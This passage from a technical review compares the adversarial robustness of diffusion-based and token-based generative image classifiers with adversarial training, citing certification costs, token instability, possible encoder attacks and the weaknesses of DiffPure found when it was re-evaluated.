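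Certifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 10,000 noisy copies, ten classes and between 100 and 1,000 noise levels, or between 10 million and 100 million network passes in total, though the paper prints figures ten times as large. Using the same noisy image for every class reduces the random variation in the comparison, so certification requires fewer noise levels. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, certification took about 28 hours per image on one GPU, even with a method that discards unlikely classes early. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 was 46.3%.

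### Classifying with image tokens

Token-based classifiers use the likelihood of tokens instead of pixels. An encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and a quantizer replaces each vector with an entry from a learned codebook. The index of that entry is a token. An autoregressive model then computes the likelihood for each class as PixelCNN does, but over tokens and with a categorical distribution over the whole codebook.

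A categorical distribution over tokens has no scale to shrink, and a patch of sky takes up only a few tokens. But the distribution also doesn't account for distance between tokens, so replacing one token with another that looks almost the same can change the class log-ratio by any amount, just as with a 256-way distribution over pixel values.

Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, built a token-based classifier on a model that represents an image as 680 tokens, from a coarse grid to a fine one. The classifier computes the likelihood for a class in one pass, while a diffusion classifier needs dozens or hundreds. After fine-tuning to strengthen the link between tokens and labels, its accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's, with 89 times less computation.

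The tokens are also unstable. Adding slight random noise to the encoder's features left the decoded image looking almost the same but changed 69% of the tokens, or about 470 of 680. If an attacker could choose the changes so that each one moved the log-ratio by 0.05 nats towards a wrong class, the total would be more than 23 nats. To make the likelihood more stable, the classifier adds up the probabilities of several noisy versions of the features. This improved clean accuracy, but the noise is added after the encoder, so it gives no guarantee about changes to the pixels.

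Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, found similar instability in other encoders. Noise could change 27% of the tokens with almost no loss of image quality when the codebook had 16,384 entries, but with 1,024 entries, quality began to suffer when about 10% changed. A larger codebook has more entries that look alike, so an attacker could probably change more tokens without a visible effect. They address the instability by adding this noise during training.

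The token-based classifier predicts the tokens in 20 random orders and averages the log-likelihoods. On ImageNet, the largest version was 81.3% accurate, compared with 77.2% for a diffusion classifier of similar size and 82.7% for DINOv2, a leading discriminative model. It was up to 25 times faster than the diffusion classifier. The average is only a lower bound on the true log-likelihood, but it was more accurate for classification than a direct estimate, which reached 76.0%. As with the ELBO weights, the score that matched the training objective classified images more accurately than a closer estimate of the likelihood.

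Sudakov and colleagues also tested classifiers on photographs with moderate Gaussian noise. The larger version of their own classifier was 65.2% accurate, the diffusion classifier 50.5%, and the improved classifier of Chen, Inouye and Gao only 5.1%, down from 71.9% on clean photographs. Random noise is much easier to withstand than an attack, so this drop is a bad sign for Chen, Inouye and Gao's classifier, and the 65.2% is only weak evidence that Sudakov and colleagues' classifier would be robust to attacks.

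Neither group set out to test adversarial attacks, but an attacker would start with the encoder. The classifier receives only tokens, so an attacker could fool it by changing a cat picture until the encoder gives it the tokens of a dog picture. The encoder is an ordinary neural network, and nothing in the token model limits how far a small pixel change can move the encoder's features. The classifier of Chen, Inouye and Gao also uses just the first 55 tokens to choose a shortlist of classes. An attack that removed the correct class from that shortlist would succeed regardless of the other 625 tokens.

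Quantization has no useful gradient, because a small change to the input either leaves a token unchanged or replaces it abruptly. A standard gradient attack on these classifiers would fail for that reason alone, as with PixelDefend. A fair test would use an approximate gradient for the quantizer, average over any random noise and token orders, and also attack the encoder's features directly.

### Compared with adversarial training today

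Diffusion-based defences have done poorly under repeated testing. The best-known one, DiffPure, adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Its developers reported 71.29% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Chen, Dong and colleagues lowered this to 44.53% by using exact gradients and larger steps. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), another evaluation found a similar 45.83%, but the estimate fell to 16.8% when researchers controlled the random draws.

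These tests concern purification rather than diffusion classifiers, and DiffPure's gradients are far noisier than a diffusion classifier's. They are still a reason for caution about the robust diffusion classifier, because its search for a more probable image is a form of purification, and much of the robustness measured for that search comes from random draws. The obvious next test is to repeat the attack with those draws fixed and known to the attacker.

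Small classifiers trained on a diffusion model's internal features also proved less robust under a stronger attack. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports good robustness without adversarial training, but *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* found that robust accuracy drops substantially once the attacker averages over the random noise. With the noise fixed, a simple classifier on such features withstood small perturbations better than a standard network but was not competitive with adversarial training.

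RobustBench doesn't accept defences that use randomness or run an optimization while classifying, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of computation. The robust diffusion classifier does both, so it can't be ranked there against adversarially trained networks. In the 2023 comparison, it took 1.43 seconds per image, compared with 0.01 seconds for those networks. For a plain diffusion classifier, the computation also grows with the number of classes, which makes a full evaluation on ImageNet impractical.

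Adversarial training therefore remains the better-tested choice against L-infinity attacks. Strong recent versions train on millions of images generated by diffusion models. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* also trains the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features, which improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The diffusion model is needed only during training, so it doesn't slow down the finished classifier.
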